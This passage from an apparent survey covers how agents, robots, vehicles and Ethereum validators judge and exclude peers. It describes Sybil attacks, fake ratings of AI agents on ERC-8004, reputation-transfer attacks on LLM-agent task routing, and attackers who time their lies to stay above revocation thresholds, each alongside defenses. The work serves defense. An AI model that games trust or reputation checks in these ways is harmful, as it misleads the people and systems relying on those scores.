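If identities are easy to create, one attacker can also set up many of them and have them praise one another, which is called a Sybil attack. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) cites a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation rule can guarantee that Sybil attacks are unprofitable. A symmetric rule depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the peers are, so an attacker can copy the pattern that an honest community would produce.

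Rules that start from peers an agent already trusts can escape this result, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this approach to rate services that sell to AI agents. A service's rating depends on chains of past payments linking it to a buyer's trusted network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 percent of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than manipulating collaborative filtering, the standard method, which relies on similarities between buyers.

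A public registry without such protection has drawn many ratings that appear to be fake. ERC-8004 is a standard that lets clients rate AI agents on blockchains. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all the ratings on three chains from its launch in early 2026 to mid-May. They flagged 74 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 91 percent on Base as coordinated fakes. Without those reviewers' ratings, 16 percent of rated agents on Ethereum, 78 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 87 percent on Base would have no valid rating left. At least 98.7 percent of the ratings on each chain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so by opening another account.

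The registry itself summarizes an agent's ratings with a mean, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would not have helped much, since the median agent needed only one extra perfect rating to reach a mean of 90. The median cost of submitting a rating was between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents. An attacker would need about half of the ratings to control a median instead of a mean, which is still affordable at these prices.

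### Lower bounds, decay and separate scores

Several designs from 2026 are meant to limit these attacks. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) presents a program that settles contradictions between claims that language-model agents write to a shared memory. It scores each claim on how recent it is, how good its evidence is and how much trust the program assigns to the agent that made it. If two claims score almost the same, the program keeps both.

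Trust is the share of an agent's past claims that an outside check found correct. For high-stakes decisions, the program uses the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval for that share. This is about 0.21 for an agent that was right on its only claim and 0.71 for one that was right on 80 out of 100, so a newcomer has to build up a record before it can have much influence. The lower bound is a cautious way to limit influence, but it would be a poor value for p in the voting formula. A p of 0.21 would give the newcomer a negative weight and reverse its votes, even though its only claim was correct.

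Trust also decays towards 0.5, with a half-life of 30 days. An agent with a score of 0.9 that becomes inactive drops to 0.7 after a month and 0.6 after two. This stops an attacker from relying on an old reputation, and it gives a falsely excluded agent a way back. But a malicious agent with a score of 0.1 also rises to 0.3 and then 0.4 just by waiting.

Jlassi and colleagues compared the program with a rule that always keeps the latest claim. On a question-answering test, the share of decisions that rejected an available correct answer was 12.2 percent with the rule and 3.9 percent with the program. However, the program decided only 21 percent of cases, compared with 89 percent for the rule. The trust scores did not cause the improvement, because the program held them all at 0.5 in this test.

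The scores did help on a synthetic test, where the error rate fell from 23.3 to 12.7 percent of decisions, but the program decided 58 percent of cases instead of 97. With trust fixed at 0.5, the error rate was 15.5 percent and the program decided only 33 percent of cases. None of the tests included attackers, so they don't show whether lower bounds or decay would stop an attacker.

The program also keeps a separate score for each domain, so an agent that has earned trust in coding still starts at 0.5 in medicine. This prevents an attacker from using a reputation earned on easy tasks to gain influence over harder ones, but it leaves the program with little evidence in each domain.

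Xia and Wang studied a compromise in which related skills can share evidence. An agent's score for phone tasks might count each phone task fully and each note-taking task at a tenth of that weight. They used public results from 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. Choosing the best agent for each skill, instead of the best agent overall, raised the average result from 0.743 to 0.784.

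Sharing evidence also lets an attacker transfer a reputation from one skill to another. Suppose an agent has completed one note-taking task perfectly and has never tried a phone task. Its phone score is (0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1), or 1, because the 0.1 weight on note-taking cancels out. Lowering that weight or limiting the number of note-taking tasks would not change the score. In Xia and Wang's test, this attack sent phone tasks to an incompetent agent. The gap in ability between the best available agent and the chosen one rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

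Refusing to share evidence for agents with no direct experience of the target task brought the gap back to zero. But Xia and Wang acknowledge that an attacker can get past this rule by attempting the target task and failing. With 24 perfect note-taking tasks and one failed phone task, the attacker's score is still 2.4/3.4, or 0.71.

### Weighted medians and revocation

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) applies reputation scores to cars that warn one another about road hazards. Cars near a hazard report it and rate one another's honesty. A central authority combines the ratings into a trust score for each car, which helps set the weight of that car's reports. If a car's score stays below 0.35 for 100 seconds, the authority revokes the car and the others ignore its reports.

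To limit collusion, the authority compares each rating with a median weighted by the raters' credibility, which depends on how closely their earlier ratings matched the consensus. Suppose two honest raters with a credibility of 0.9 rate a car at 0.9, and three attackers with a credibility of 0.3 rate it at 0. The ordinary median is 0, but the weighted median is 0.9 because the honest raters hold two thirds of the total credibility. With these credibilities, the honest raters determine the weighted median until attackers make up three quarters of the raters. Beyond that point the attackers set the consensus, so they gain credibility and the honest raters lose it.

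Abasıkeleş-Turgut tested the system in traffic simulations with 14 kinds of attack and up to 40 percent of the cars attacking. It excluded 1.3 percent of honest cars on average, and 0.3 percent when there were no attackers. In the worst case, 40 percent of the cars lied constantly about hazards and other cars, and the system excluded 20.7 percent of the honest ones. In a subset of the tests, replacing the weighted median with an ordinary one raised the average share of honest cars excluded from 1.4 to 4.4 percent. Every car had one fixed identity, so the tests did not cover Sybil attacks or whitewashing.

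Attackers who knew the revocation threshold were much harder to catch. They lied about serious hazards only while their scores were safely above it, and otherwise behaved honestly. With a quarter of the cars attacking, this strategy reduced the system's F1 score from 0.95 to 0.56. The F1 score combines the share of attackers caught with the share of revocations that were correct. Yet the cars' error rate in judging whether hazards were real stayed at about 4 percent, because the attackers had to tell the truth most of the time to protect their scores.

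## Robots that test whether their neighbours are genuine

Reputation systems work poorly when an attacker can open a new account for a few cents. Robots that communicate by radio have another source of evidence, because the signal carrying each message depends on where the sender is. Yemini and colleagues designed a consensus protocol in which robots use this evidence to decide which peers' values to average with their own. It works even if malicious robots outnumber honest ones, provided that the evidence is right on average.

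### Evidence from a radio signal

In a Sybil attack on a group of robots, one robot might transmit under five names and report the same false value under each. Its neighbours (the peers that can hear it directly) would then give it as much influence as five robots.

A receiving robot can measure how strongly a signal arrives from each direction, which gives the signal a profile. Messages from the same transmitter have very similar profiles even when they are sent under different names, so five names with nearly the same profile probably belong to one robot. The receiver turns this comparison into a trust observation, a number between 0 and 1. A value above 1/2 suggests that the sender is genuine, a value below 1/2 suggests that it is not, and exactly 1/2 is uninformative. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related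 test that checks the direction a signal comes from to detect robots that lie about their location.

These tests check a robot's identity and position, but not whether its message is true. A hijacked robot with its own radio could pass both and still report any value. Yemini and colleagues define a malicious agent as one that departs from the averaging rule, and assume that observations of such agents are below 1/2 on average. That assumption is reasonable for a Sybil attack, but catching a hijacked robot would take a different kind of evidence.

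The protocol also depends on attackers being unable to fake the signal. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that no robot can manipulate the observation attached to its own messages. An attacker could presumably pass the profile test by placing a separate transmitter in the field for each false name, but would have to pay for the hardware.

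### Adding up the observations

A single observation is too noisy to rely on, so each robot keeps a running total for each neighbour:

total = sum of (observation − 1/2)

The robot trusts a neighbour as long as the total for that neighbour is zero or more. It divides its weight equally among itself and its trusted neighbours, and gives all other robots zero. With three trusted neighbours, it gives each a quarter and keeps a quarter. The designer can also cap each neighbour's share, for instance at a tenth, in which case the robot keeps the rest.

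Suppose the first four observations of a neighbour are 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. The total after each one is 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, so the robot trusts the neighbour for two steps, ignores it for one, and then trusts it again.

The robot ignores an excluded neighbour's values but keeps testing its signal, so an honest neighbour that had an unlucky start can be included again. This makes exclusion much easier to reverse than in a reputation system where nobody deals with a peer that has a bad score.

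### How often the rule misjudges a neighbour

If observations of an honest neighbour average 1/2 + c, the amounts by which t observations exceed 1/2 have an expected total of tc. The robot misjudges the neighbour if the actual total is negative. Yemini and colleagues bound the probability of this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random quantities.

The derivation is short. Write S for the total and pick any positive number s. Whenever S is negative, e^(−sS) is greater than 1, so the probability that S is negative can't exceed the average value of e^(−sS). If the observations are independent, this average is a product of t factors, one for each observation. Each observation lies in a range of length 1, and Hoeffding's lemma then implies that each factor is at most exp(−sc + s²/8). Therefore:

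P(S < 0) ≤ exp(t(−sc + s²/8))

The right-hand side is smallest when s = 4c, which gives

P(S < 0) ≤ exp(−2tc²)

With c = 0.1, the probability of misjudging an honest neighbour is at most about 0.14 after 100 observations and 0.00005 after 500. Because c is squared in the bound, evidence half as strong takes four times as many observations for the same assurance. The same bound applies to the probability of trusting a malicious neighbour, with c replaced by how far that neighbour's average falls below 1/2.

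The bound holds for any distribution of observations with the given average, so it can greatly overstate the probability of a mistake. In Yemini and colleagues' noisiest simulation, c was 0.05 and the observations had a standard deviation of about 0.17. After 100 observations the bound is 0.61, but a normal approximation puts the actual probability at about 0.002. Yemini and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for cases where the variance is known.

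### What the protocol guarantees

The main results rest on four assumptions:

- The honest robots form a connected network, so that any two of them are linked by a chain of honest robots.
- Observations average above 1/2 for honest neighbours and below 1/2 for malicious ones.
- Observations are independent, and their distribution for a given pair of robots doesn't change over time.
- All values lie within a known range, so a robot that reports something outside it gives itself away.

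Under these assumptions, with probability 1, there is a finite time after which every honest robot classifies all its neighbours correctly. This is because the error bounds shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. With c = 0.1, the sum is about 50, so a robot misclassifies a given honest neighbour in at most about 50 steps on average, even if the protocol runs forever. But the robots cannot detect when they have made their last mistake.

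The honest robots also converge on a single value, again with probability 1. Once they stop misjudging their neighbours, they run DeGroot's averaging rule on a connected network of honest robots, and malicious robots have no further influence.

The third result is a bound on the damage done before then. For any probability below 1, Yemini and colleagues calculate how far the final value can be from the value the honest robots would have reached on their own, and this limit holds with at least that probability. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023), a survey of this kind of evidence, lists similar guarantees for groups that jointly solve an optimisation problem.

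None of these results depends on a limit on the number of malicious robots. The classical limits don't apply because the robots don't rely on messages alone. Each robot judges each neighbour by that neighbour's own signal, so adding more attackers doesn't make any one of them look more genuine.

The number of malicious robots still matters in two ways. A robot with more malicious neighbours is more likely to be wrong about at least one of them at any given moment. And if the only route between two groups of honest robots runs through malicious ones, excluding them splits the network and the two groups may never agree.

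### Waiting before the first average

A robot can reverse an exclusion, but under this protocol it can't undo a malicious neighbour's past influence. In the earlier example, A starts at 10, B starts at 20 and C always reports 100. If A and B both trust C in the first round, they move to 43.3. If they then exclude C for good, they stay at 43.3 instead of settling at 15. Trusting C for a second round would have moved them to 62.2.

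Wrongly excluding an honest peer also has a lasting, though usually smaller, effect. If A ignores both B and C in the first round while B trusts only A, A stays at 10 and B moves to 15. Once A trusts B again, they settle at 12.5.

Yemini and colleagues therefore have the robots begin with an observation window, in which they collect trust observations but keep their starting values. When the window ends, the robots begin averaging and continue to update their totals. The bound on the final error shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer.

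The simulations had 15 honest robots and up to 30 malicious ones, each of which could reach every honest robot. Observations averaged 0.55 for honest neighbours and 0.45 for malicious ones. The honest robots' starting values averaged about −1. In one attack, every malicious robot reported 5, the largest value allowed. In the other, they reported values close to the honest average and shifted it gradually, which is harder to detect from the values alone. On this network, the classical connectivity limit would have allowed only two malicious robots.

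When the robots waited 150 steps before averaging, the mean error over 500 runs was negligible for both attacks at every noise level. With a wait of 100 steps it was small, even with 30 malicious robots. A rough calculation for the noisiest setting helps explain why the wait had to be this long. The table shows how many of the 450 links between the 15 honest robots and the 30 malicious ones the honest robots would still wrongly trust when they start averaging.

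| Length of window | Chance of trusting a given malicious neighbour | Expected mistakes among 450 links |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 percent | 34 |
| 50 | 2 percent | 9 |
| 100 | 0.2 percent | 0.9 |
| 150 | 0.02 percent | 0.1 |

The formal guarantee is far weaker than these results. In this setting, the formula guarantees a final error below 0.5 with 90 percent probability only if the robots wait about 3,500 steps, more than 20 times as long as they appear to need in the simulations.

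The simulations also drew their trust observations from a chosen distribution instead of taking them from real radios. They therefore tested the averaging method but not its most important assumption, that real radios would produce similar observations.

### Easing in instead of waiting

A fixed window is awkward if the robots have to act soon, and it requires them all to start averaging at the same time. Ballotta and Yemini (2024), in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)*, replace it with a gradual transition. In each round, a robot mixes its starting value with the average of its trusted neighbours' values and its own:

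new value = λ × starting value + (1 − λ) × trusted average

Ballotta and Yemini call λ the confidence parameter, although a high λ means low confidence in the robot's judgements of its neighbours. λ starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. Yemini and colleagues' window is the special case in which λ is 1 until the window ends and 0 afterwards.

Suppose λ is 0.9 when A and B mistakenly trust C in the first round. A moves to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 43.3 = 13.3 and B moves to 22.3, so the mistake does far less damage than before. The robots still agree eventually because λ falls to zero. If it stayed at 0.9, each robot would remain tied to its own starting value and they would generally never agree.

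λ should fade more slowly when the evidence is weaker. Ballotta and Yemini simulated 50 honest agents and 10 malicious ones that reported about twice the correct value. When observations averaged 0.7 for honest neighbours and 0.3 for malicious ones, the error was smallest if λ halved about every 14 steps. When the averages were 0.55 and 0.45, the error was smallest if λ halved about every 69 steps.

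These results suggest that λ can fade too slowly as well as too quickly. The later analysis by Ballotta and colleagues suggests instead that a slower fade reduces the final error but delays agreement. The 2024 simulations stopped after 1,000 steps, so some of the error measured with slow fades may have arisen because the robots were still converging.

Ballotta and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation of vehicles. Two platoons of ten honest vehicles each had to agree on a common speed while ten malicious vehicles reported the maximum of 40. Each honest vehicle had two honest neighbours and two malicious ones, and losing any link between honest vehicles would have split the group. The evidence was poor, with about 35 percent of observations of honest vehicles suggesting they were malicious and 40 percent of observations of malicious vehicles suggesting they were honest.

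Ballotta and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the vehicles were more than 0.1 from the correct speed after 1,200 steps. Runs almost always failed when the window ended before the vehicles had made their last mistake. The researchers then searched for the rate of fading that brought the gradual transition's failure rate closest to that of a 200-step window. At that rate, the average error over all runs was 0.14 with the window and 0.027 with the gradual transition. Among failed runs, the average error was 4.1 with the window and 0.58 with the gradual transition.

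So easing in seems to make failures less severe. But a designer still has to choose the rate in advance without knowing how good the evidence will be, and every robot has to use the same rate. Ballotta and colleagues report from earlier work that if each robot set its own λ, the group would miss the correct value even with no attackers present.

### Undoing a neighbour's past influence

Robots can also correct early mistakes later instead of limiting them at the start. In *Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations* (Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García, 2023), each agent keeps a record of its exchanges with every neighbour. When it stops trusting a neighbour, it reverses the combined effect of their exchanges, and it restores that effect if it later trusts the neighbour again.

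In a group of N agents, each trusted neighbour moves an agent's value towards its own by 1/N of the difference in each round. In the example with A, B and C, C's first message raises A's value by (100 − 10)/3, or 30, and B's by (100 − 20)/3, or 26.7. With the adjustments A and B make to each other's values, both reach 43.3. When they stop trusting C, A subtracts 30 and B subtracts 26.7, which leaves them at 13.3 and 16.7. Further averaging brings both to 15, the same value they would have reached without C.

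Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García prove that this works in general. If the honest agents form a connected network and eventually judge all their neighbours correctly, they converge on the exact average of their own starting values, however often they revise those judgements. Yemini and colleagues' running totals meet the condition on judgements with probability 1. In principle, robots that combined the two methods could start averaging immediately and still reach the correct average. But they might have to act on bad values before then, which would be dangerous if the value were a vehicle's speed.

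At every step, an honest agent's value equals its starting value plus the net effect of its exchanges with the neighbours it currently trusts. An agent can use the same records, with occasional information from a neighbour's own neighbours, to check whether this equation holds for that neighbour.

The arithmetic test gives evidence about whether a robot follows the protocol, which the radio profile doesn't. A hijacked robot that passes the identity test could still fail the arithmetic test. However, a robot that lies about its starting value and then averages correctly looks just like an honest robot that started with that value.

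Robots can also share their verdicts, which is useful in directed networks, where a robot may send messages to peers that it can't hear and so can't test. In related work by Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García, each agent judges the neighbours it can hear and passes on its verdicts until they have spread through the whole network. But robots then depend on what others say about third parties, so a malicious robot that passes the radio test could vouch for its accomplices.

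None of this evidence shows a robot's motive. A malicious robot and one with corrupted memory may fail the same checks, although operators would want to investigate the first and repair the second. A malicious robot can also pass every check until it would gain from breaking the protocol.

### Attackers who take breaks

An attacker can defeat the running total by behaving properly most of the time. Suppose observations average 0.6 for honest robots and 0.4 for a malicious robot while it is attacking. If it attacks 30 percent of the time and looks honest otherwise, its observations average 0.54, so its total keeps rising and its neighbours will almost certainly trust it indefinitely. The cars that lied only while their trust scores were safe used a similar strategy. Akgün and colleagues cite earlier work showing that intermittent attacks can do more harm than constant ones.

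To solve this, each robot compares its neighbours with one another instead of with a fixed standard. It finds the neighbour with the highest total and excludes any whose total is too far behind. The permitted gap grows over time, but more slowly than the number of observations. This works because the gap between two honest neighbours comes only from noise and grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations, whereas the gap between an honest neighbour and one that attacks at a steady rate grows in proportion to that number.

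Suppose the permitted gap after t observations is t^0.6. The robot that attacks 30 percent of the time falls behind an honest one by 0.06 per step on average, so its neighbours exclude it after about 1,100 steps. If it attacked only 5 percent of the time, they would take about 100,000 steps to exclude it.

Comparison also helps against a robot that behaves well for 1,000 steps and then attacks constantly. Under the original rule, the robot has built up a total of about 100 by then and loses only 0.1 per step, so it keeps its neighbours' trust for another 1,000 steps. Under the comparison rule, the neighbours exclude it after about 400 steps.

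Akgün and colleagues prove that the probability of misjudging a neighbour shrinks towards zero even if attackers decide when to attack based on their own past attacks, provided they attack often enough for the gap to outgrow the permitted gap. An attacker can avoid this by attacking less and less often. For example, if it attacked at step t with probability 1/√t, it would make about 200 attacks in the first 10,000 steps and still stay within the permitted gap.

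The comparison rule can also exclude an honest robot in a new way. Akgün and colleagues assume that all honest neighbours have the same average observation. Suppose one honest robot has a worse antenna, and its observations average 0.55 while the others' average 0.6. The original rule would come to trust it, because 0.55 is above 1/2. Under the comparison rule, it falls behind by 0.05 per step, and its neighbours exclude it after about 1,800 steps. The gap keeps growing, so the robot is unlikely ever to regain their trust.

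## Ethereum validators that lose their vote for provable offences

The robots exclude a neighbour that is probably malicious, so they sometimes exclude an honest one by chance. Ethereum, a public network that keeps a shared record of payments and computer programs, forces a participant out for misconduct only if someone proves that it broke a rule. Participants deposit money as a guarantee of good conduct, and an offender loses some or all of it.

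### Votes backed by money

Ethereum's record is a chain of blocks, each containing a batch of transactions. Validators propose blocks and vote on which ones belong in the chain. To run a validator, an owner has to lock up, or stake, at least 32 ether (ETH), the network's currency.

A validator's weight is its share of all the ETH staked. The total was 43.8 million ETH at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026), so a validator with 32 ETH had less than a millionth of the weight. Splitting a stake among many identities doesn't increase its weight, which removes the main benefit of a Sybil attack. Past conduct doesn't increase it either, so a new validator has the same weight as one with the same stake that has voted correctly for years.

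Validators take turns proposing a block every 12 seconds, and each votes once per epoch, which is 32 turns, or 6.4 minutes. Part of the vote is a link from a source checkpoint that the validators have already approved to a later target checkpoint. Checkpoints are blocks at the start of epochs. If validators with two thirds of the stake vote for the same link, they approve its target. If the link joins consecutive checkpoints, they also make its source final, so honest validators will never switch to a history that leaves it out. These rules come from *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017).

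### Two signatures as proof

Prysm's *Slashing*, part of the manual for one of the programs that validators run, lists three offences:

- A proposer signs two different blocks for the same slot, the 12-second turn in which it may propose one.
- A validator signs two different votes with the same target epoch, which is a double vote.
- A validator signs a vote that spans another of its votes, such as one from epoch 4 to epoch 7 and one from epoch 5 to epoch 6. This is a surround vote.

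In each case, the evidence is two messages digitally signed by the same validator. Nobody can forge the signature without the validator's secret key, so anyone can confirm the offence by comparing the messages, without trusting the person who reported it or knowing anything about the validator's past. Signed orders expose a disloyal commander to Lamport's generals in the same way. Buterin and Griffith dropped two rules from an earlier version of Casper so that people could check an offence without knowing the state of the chain.

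The signatures prove what the validator's key signed, but not why. An operator who runs the same key on two computers by mistake can produce the same evidence as an attacker, and so can someone who steals the key. To infer intent, an observer would need Bayes' rule and an estimate of how often honest operators make such mistakes.

The method also depends on rules that honest software never has a reason to break. DeGroot's agents announce a new value in every round, so two contradictory signed statements from the same agent would not prove an offence. To get this kind of proof, a group would have to require each member to sign only one answer per question.

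Second-hand records are much less reliable than the signatures themselves. *Don't Trust, Verify* examined data from Beaconcha.in, a popular website for looking up Ethereum activity, and found that more than 75 percent of the apparent slashable acts were the website's recording errors, which looked like offences that had gone unpunished. A group that relied on the website would have excluded validators that had done nothing wrong.

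### What happens to an offender

A validator that commits one of these offences is slashed, which means it loses part of its stake and is permanently removed. Suppose a validator with 32 ETH casts a double vote. Someone who spots the two votes publishes them, and the next proposer can include them in a block.

Under *Electra*, the Ethereum specification that sets the current penalties, the chain then deducts 1/4096 of the offender's stake, or about 0.0078 ETH, and gives the proposer a reward of the same size. The code also allows a separate reward for whoever found the evidence, but Ethereum doesn't use it because a proposer could steal the report, as Benjamin Edgington explains in *Slashing*, a chapter of the online handbook eth2book. Volunteers seem to find offences quickly enough without the reward, and only one vigilant volunteer is needed.

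The offender also joins the queue to leave. From then on, the chain penalises it as if it were absent, even if it keeps voting, and any block it proposes is invalid. The owner can't withdraw the remaining money for at least 8,192 epochs, or about 36 days. At the current level of staking, penalties for missed votes add up to about 0.05 ETH over that time, so a lone offender loses more from them than from the initial penalty.

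Halfway through the delay, the chain imposes a further penalty that depends on how many others it has slashed:

extra penalty = stake × 3 × (slashed stake / total stake)

The slashed stake includes every validator slashed in the 18 days before or after the offender. The extra penalty can't exceed the offender's whole stake. With 43.8 million ETH staked, a validator with 32 ETH would lose these amounts:

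| Stake slashed within the period | Extra penalty |
|---|---|
| This validator only | 0.00007 ETH |
| 40 validators with 32 ETH each | 0.0028 ETH |
| 1 percent of all stake | 0.96 ETH |
| 10 percent of all stake | 9.6 ETH |
| A third or more of all stake | 32 ETH |

After the delay, the owner can withdraw whatever is left. The slashed key can never vote again, but the owner can stake the money under a new one. This kind of whitewashing matters less than it does in a reputation system, because a new validator's weight is limited by how much its owner stakes.

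Buterin and Griffith originally proposed taking an offender's entire stake every time, but Ethereum has always been more lenient. According to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*, the initial penalty for a 32 ETH validator started at 0.25 ETH and rose to 1 ETH before the Electra upgrade cut it to 0.0078 ETH. Edgington had argued for abolishing the initial penalty because its only effect so far had been to punish small owners for setting up their computers badly.

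The extra penalty works as a crude test of intent. A single double vote is probably a mistake, whereas an attack on finality would need many validators to break the rules at about the same time. But a large mistake can look like an attack. If an honest operator with a tenth of all stake accidentally ran all its keys on two machines at once, it would lose 30 percent of its stake.

### Mistakes and one attack

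Rated's *Slashings*, a running count that includes cases from March 2026, lists 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents. Of these validators, 227 belonged to people staking on their own and 243 to operators with more than 5,000 validators. Edgington writes that every slashing but one seems to have happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines.

In one of the larger incidents, Ethereum slashed 40 validators on 10 September 2025. All of them used SSV, a system that spreads the work of running a validator among several operators. In the timeline in SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), the first validator was slashed at 11:51 UTC for signing two votes for the same epoch. The other 39, all belonging to the staking company Ankr, followed from 13:17. SSV's staff contacted Ankr at 13:38, and Ankr shut down the affected operators seven minutes later. At 15:44, Ankr confirmed that a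 maintenance mistake had started a second copy of its validators outside SSV.

CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported that one of the validators had lost 0.3 ETH, then worth about $1,300. This is much more than the initial penalty on a 32 ETH stake, so the validator may have had a larger stake.

SSV Network had an interest in clearing its own software, but Ankr had no similar interest in blaming itself. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), a notice from a community of Ethereum stakers, also attributes the slashings to operator error. The cause is therefore clear for Ankr's 39 validators, but less certain for the first validator, because SSV Network found only one of the two signatures in its logs and was still investigating with the owner.

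Ethereum slashed Ankr's validators on sound evidence that they had cast conflicting votes. The evidence proved that the validators had been unreliable, but Ankr had no bad intent. The protocol responded by removing the validators permanently.

The exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks from specialist builders to proposers. A proposer normally has to sign a block's header, a short summary, before seeing the transactions inside. *Equivocation attacks in mev-boost and ePBS* (D'Amato and Neuder, 2023) explains that a malicious proposer can sign two headers, one to see the builder's block and the other to publish its own. According to Flashbots' *Post mortem*, a proposer exploited a flaw in a relay in April 2023 to steal about $20 million from automated traders. Slashing removed the validator, but the penalty was far too small to deter the theft. The initial penalty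 was at most 1 ETH, then worth less than $2,000, and is now even smaller.

### Identifying who broke finality

Slashing is better suited to attacks on finality. Buterin and Griffith prove that validators can finalise two conflicting checkpoints only if those with at least a third of the stake cast double or surround votes. They call this property accountable safety.

Suppose there are 90 validators with equal stakes, so approving a checkpoint takes 60 votes. If two conflicting checkpoints from the same epoch each get 60 votes, that makes 120 votes from 90 validators. At least 30 validators must have voted for both, and their signatures prove it.

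The conflicting checkpoints may also come from different epochs. Suppose one history finalises checkpoint 5, which takes 60 votes for a link from 5 to 6, while another finalises checkpoint 9. The second history needs a series of links leading up to 9. If one of them ends at 5 or 6, at least 30 validators have cast a double vote. Otherwise, some link must jump over both checkpoints, for instance from 4 to 7. At least 30 validators voted for both this link and the one from 5 to 6, which is a surround vote.

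Under the classical limit, agreement can fail once one-third of the voting power is faulty. With accountable safety, the group can then identify the culprits. With 43.8 million ETH staked, the culprits would hold at least 14.6 million, and the extra penalty would take all of it if the chain slashed them within the same period. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), which presents an early version of Ethereum's full protocol, notes that researchers have checked Casper's proof with Coq, a program for verifying mathematics.

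Collecting the penalty is harder than identifying who owes it. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) points out that a chain can slash validators only if the chain still works after the attack and the validators haven't yet withdrawn their money. eth2book's *Part 3* explains that a validator that leaves voluntarily can be slashed for only about 27 hours after its exit.

Validators that once held two thirds of the stake could therefore withdraw it and then sign a false history without losing any of it. To protect users, Buterin and Griffith have them never abandon a block they have seen finalised, and check the chain every month or two. A newcomer who has seen neither history can't tell from the signatures alone which came first, so they have to ask someone trustworthy.

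### Shrinking the weight of absent validators

Validators with more than a third of the stake can also stop finality by not voting. Not voting produces no contradictory signatures, so Ethereum uses a different mechanism, the inactivity leak, which gradually reduces the stakes of absent validators.

The leak starts when more than four epochs pass without a new final checkpoint. Each validator has an inactivity score, which rises by 4 for every epoch it misses and falls by 1 for every correct and timely vote. In each epoch, the validator loses:

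loss = stake × score / 2^26

An absent validator's score rises steadily, so its total loss grows roughly with the square of the time it is absent. It has lost about 0.15 percent of its stake after a day, 7 percent after a week and 39 percent after 18 days.

If validators with 40 percent of the stake go offline, their stake shrinks to 30 percent of the original total after about two weeks. The 60 percent still online is then two thirds of the remaining stake, so finality resumes. eth2book's *Inactivity leak* calculates that a validator that stays offline for almost three weeks loses so much stake that the chain removes it.

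The leak requires much weaker evidence than slashing, since a power cut looks the same as a deliberate refusal to vote, but its penalties are also milder. A validator that votes at least 80 percent of the time loses almost nothing, because four correct votes cancel out one missed vote. One that comes back online before removal can keep voting with its remaining stake, but doesn't recover what it lost. The first leak on the main network came in May 2023, during a delay in finality that lasted nine epochs, or about an hour.

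The leak also weakens accountable safety. If a network failure splits the validators into two equal halves, each half's chain counts the other half as absent and reduces that half's stake. After about three weeks, each half can finalise its own history. Buterin and Griffith acknowledge that this would produce two conflicting histories without any validator committing a slashable offence.

In *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS*, Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni (2024) show that malicious validators could speed this up or use the leak to raise their own share of the stake above a third. For example, if malicious validators with 20 percent of the stake voted on both sides of the split, each side would have 60 percent online and could finalise after two weeks instead of three. These votes would be slashable, but honest validators couldn't compare them until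 the network reconnected. Pavloff and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely, mainly because the conditions would have to last so long.

An attacker might also cause a leak by blocking other validators' votes, so that they lose stake while the attacker keeps voting. Ethereum pays nobody for voting during a leak, to make this attack more expensive.

### Misconduct within the rules

A proposer who censors a rival's transactions signs only one block, and that block is valid. Other validators may suspect censorship, but the transactions could have arrived late. Several large operators could also agree to delay the same rival's transactions without committing a slashable offence.

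*MetaMask Starts Ethereum Validator Exits After Staking Incident* (Jones, 2026) reports that the wallet company MetaMask began withdrawing thousands of validators in October 2026 after their rewards were redirected to an unexpected address. The slashing rules don't cover redirecting rewards, because it doesn't require conflicting blocks or votes.

Attackers who control enough of the proposers can avoid slashing by censoring the proof of their own double votes. Buterin and Griffith expect honest validators to notice this and start a separate chain without the attackers. Users would then choose which of the two chains to value. That choice would depend on who they thought was acting in bad faith, a judgement that slashing otherwise makes unnecessary.

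Slashing also wouldn't catch a consistent liar. If C, the stubborn agent in the three-agent example, had to sign its reports, it could sign a false reading of 100 in every round and never contradict itself.

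## Agents that judge one another by explicit moral rules

Ethereum's slashing rules cover only a few offences, all of them contradictions between signed messages, but an agent with a list of moral rules can judge almost anything it sees a peer do. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) presents a design for such agents, which use the same procedure to choose their own actions and to judge everyone else's.

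### The good and the right

Each agent has a theory of the good that it uses to judge which actions are moral. The theory starts from values and descriptions of what supports them, such as that giving to a poor agent supports generosity. Moral rules then rate actions or values in particular circumstances. For example, rules might rate killing a human as immoral and honesty towards a liar as "quite good".

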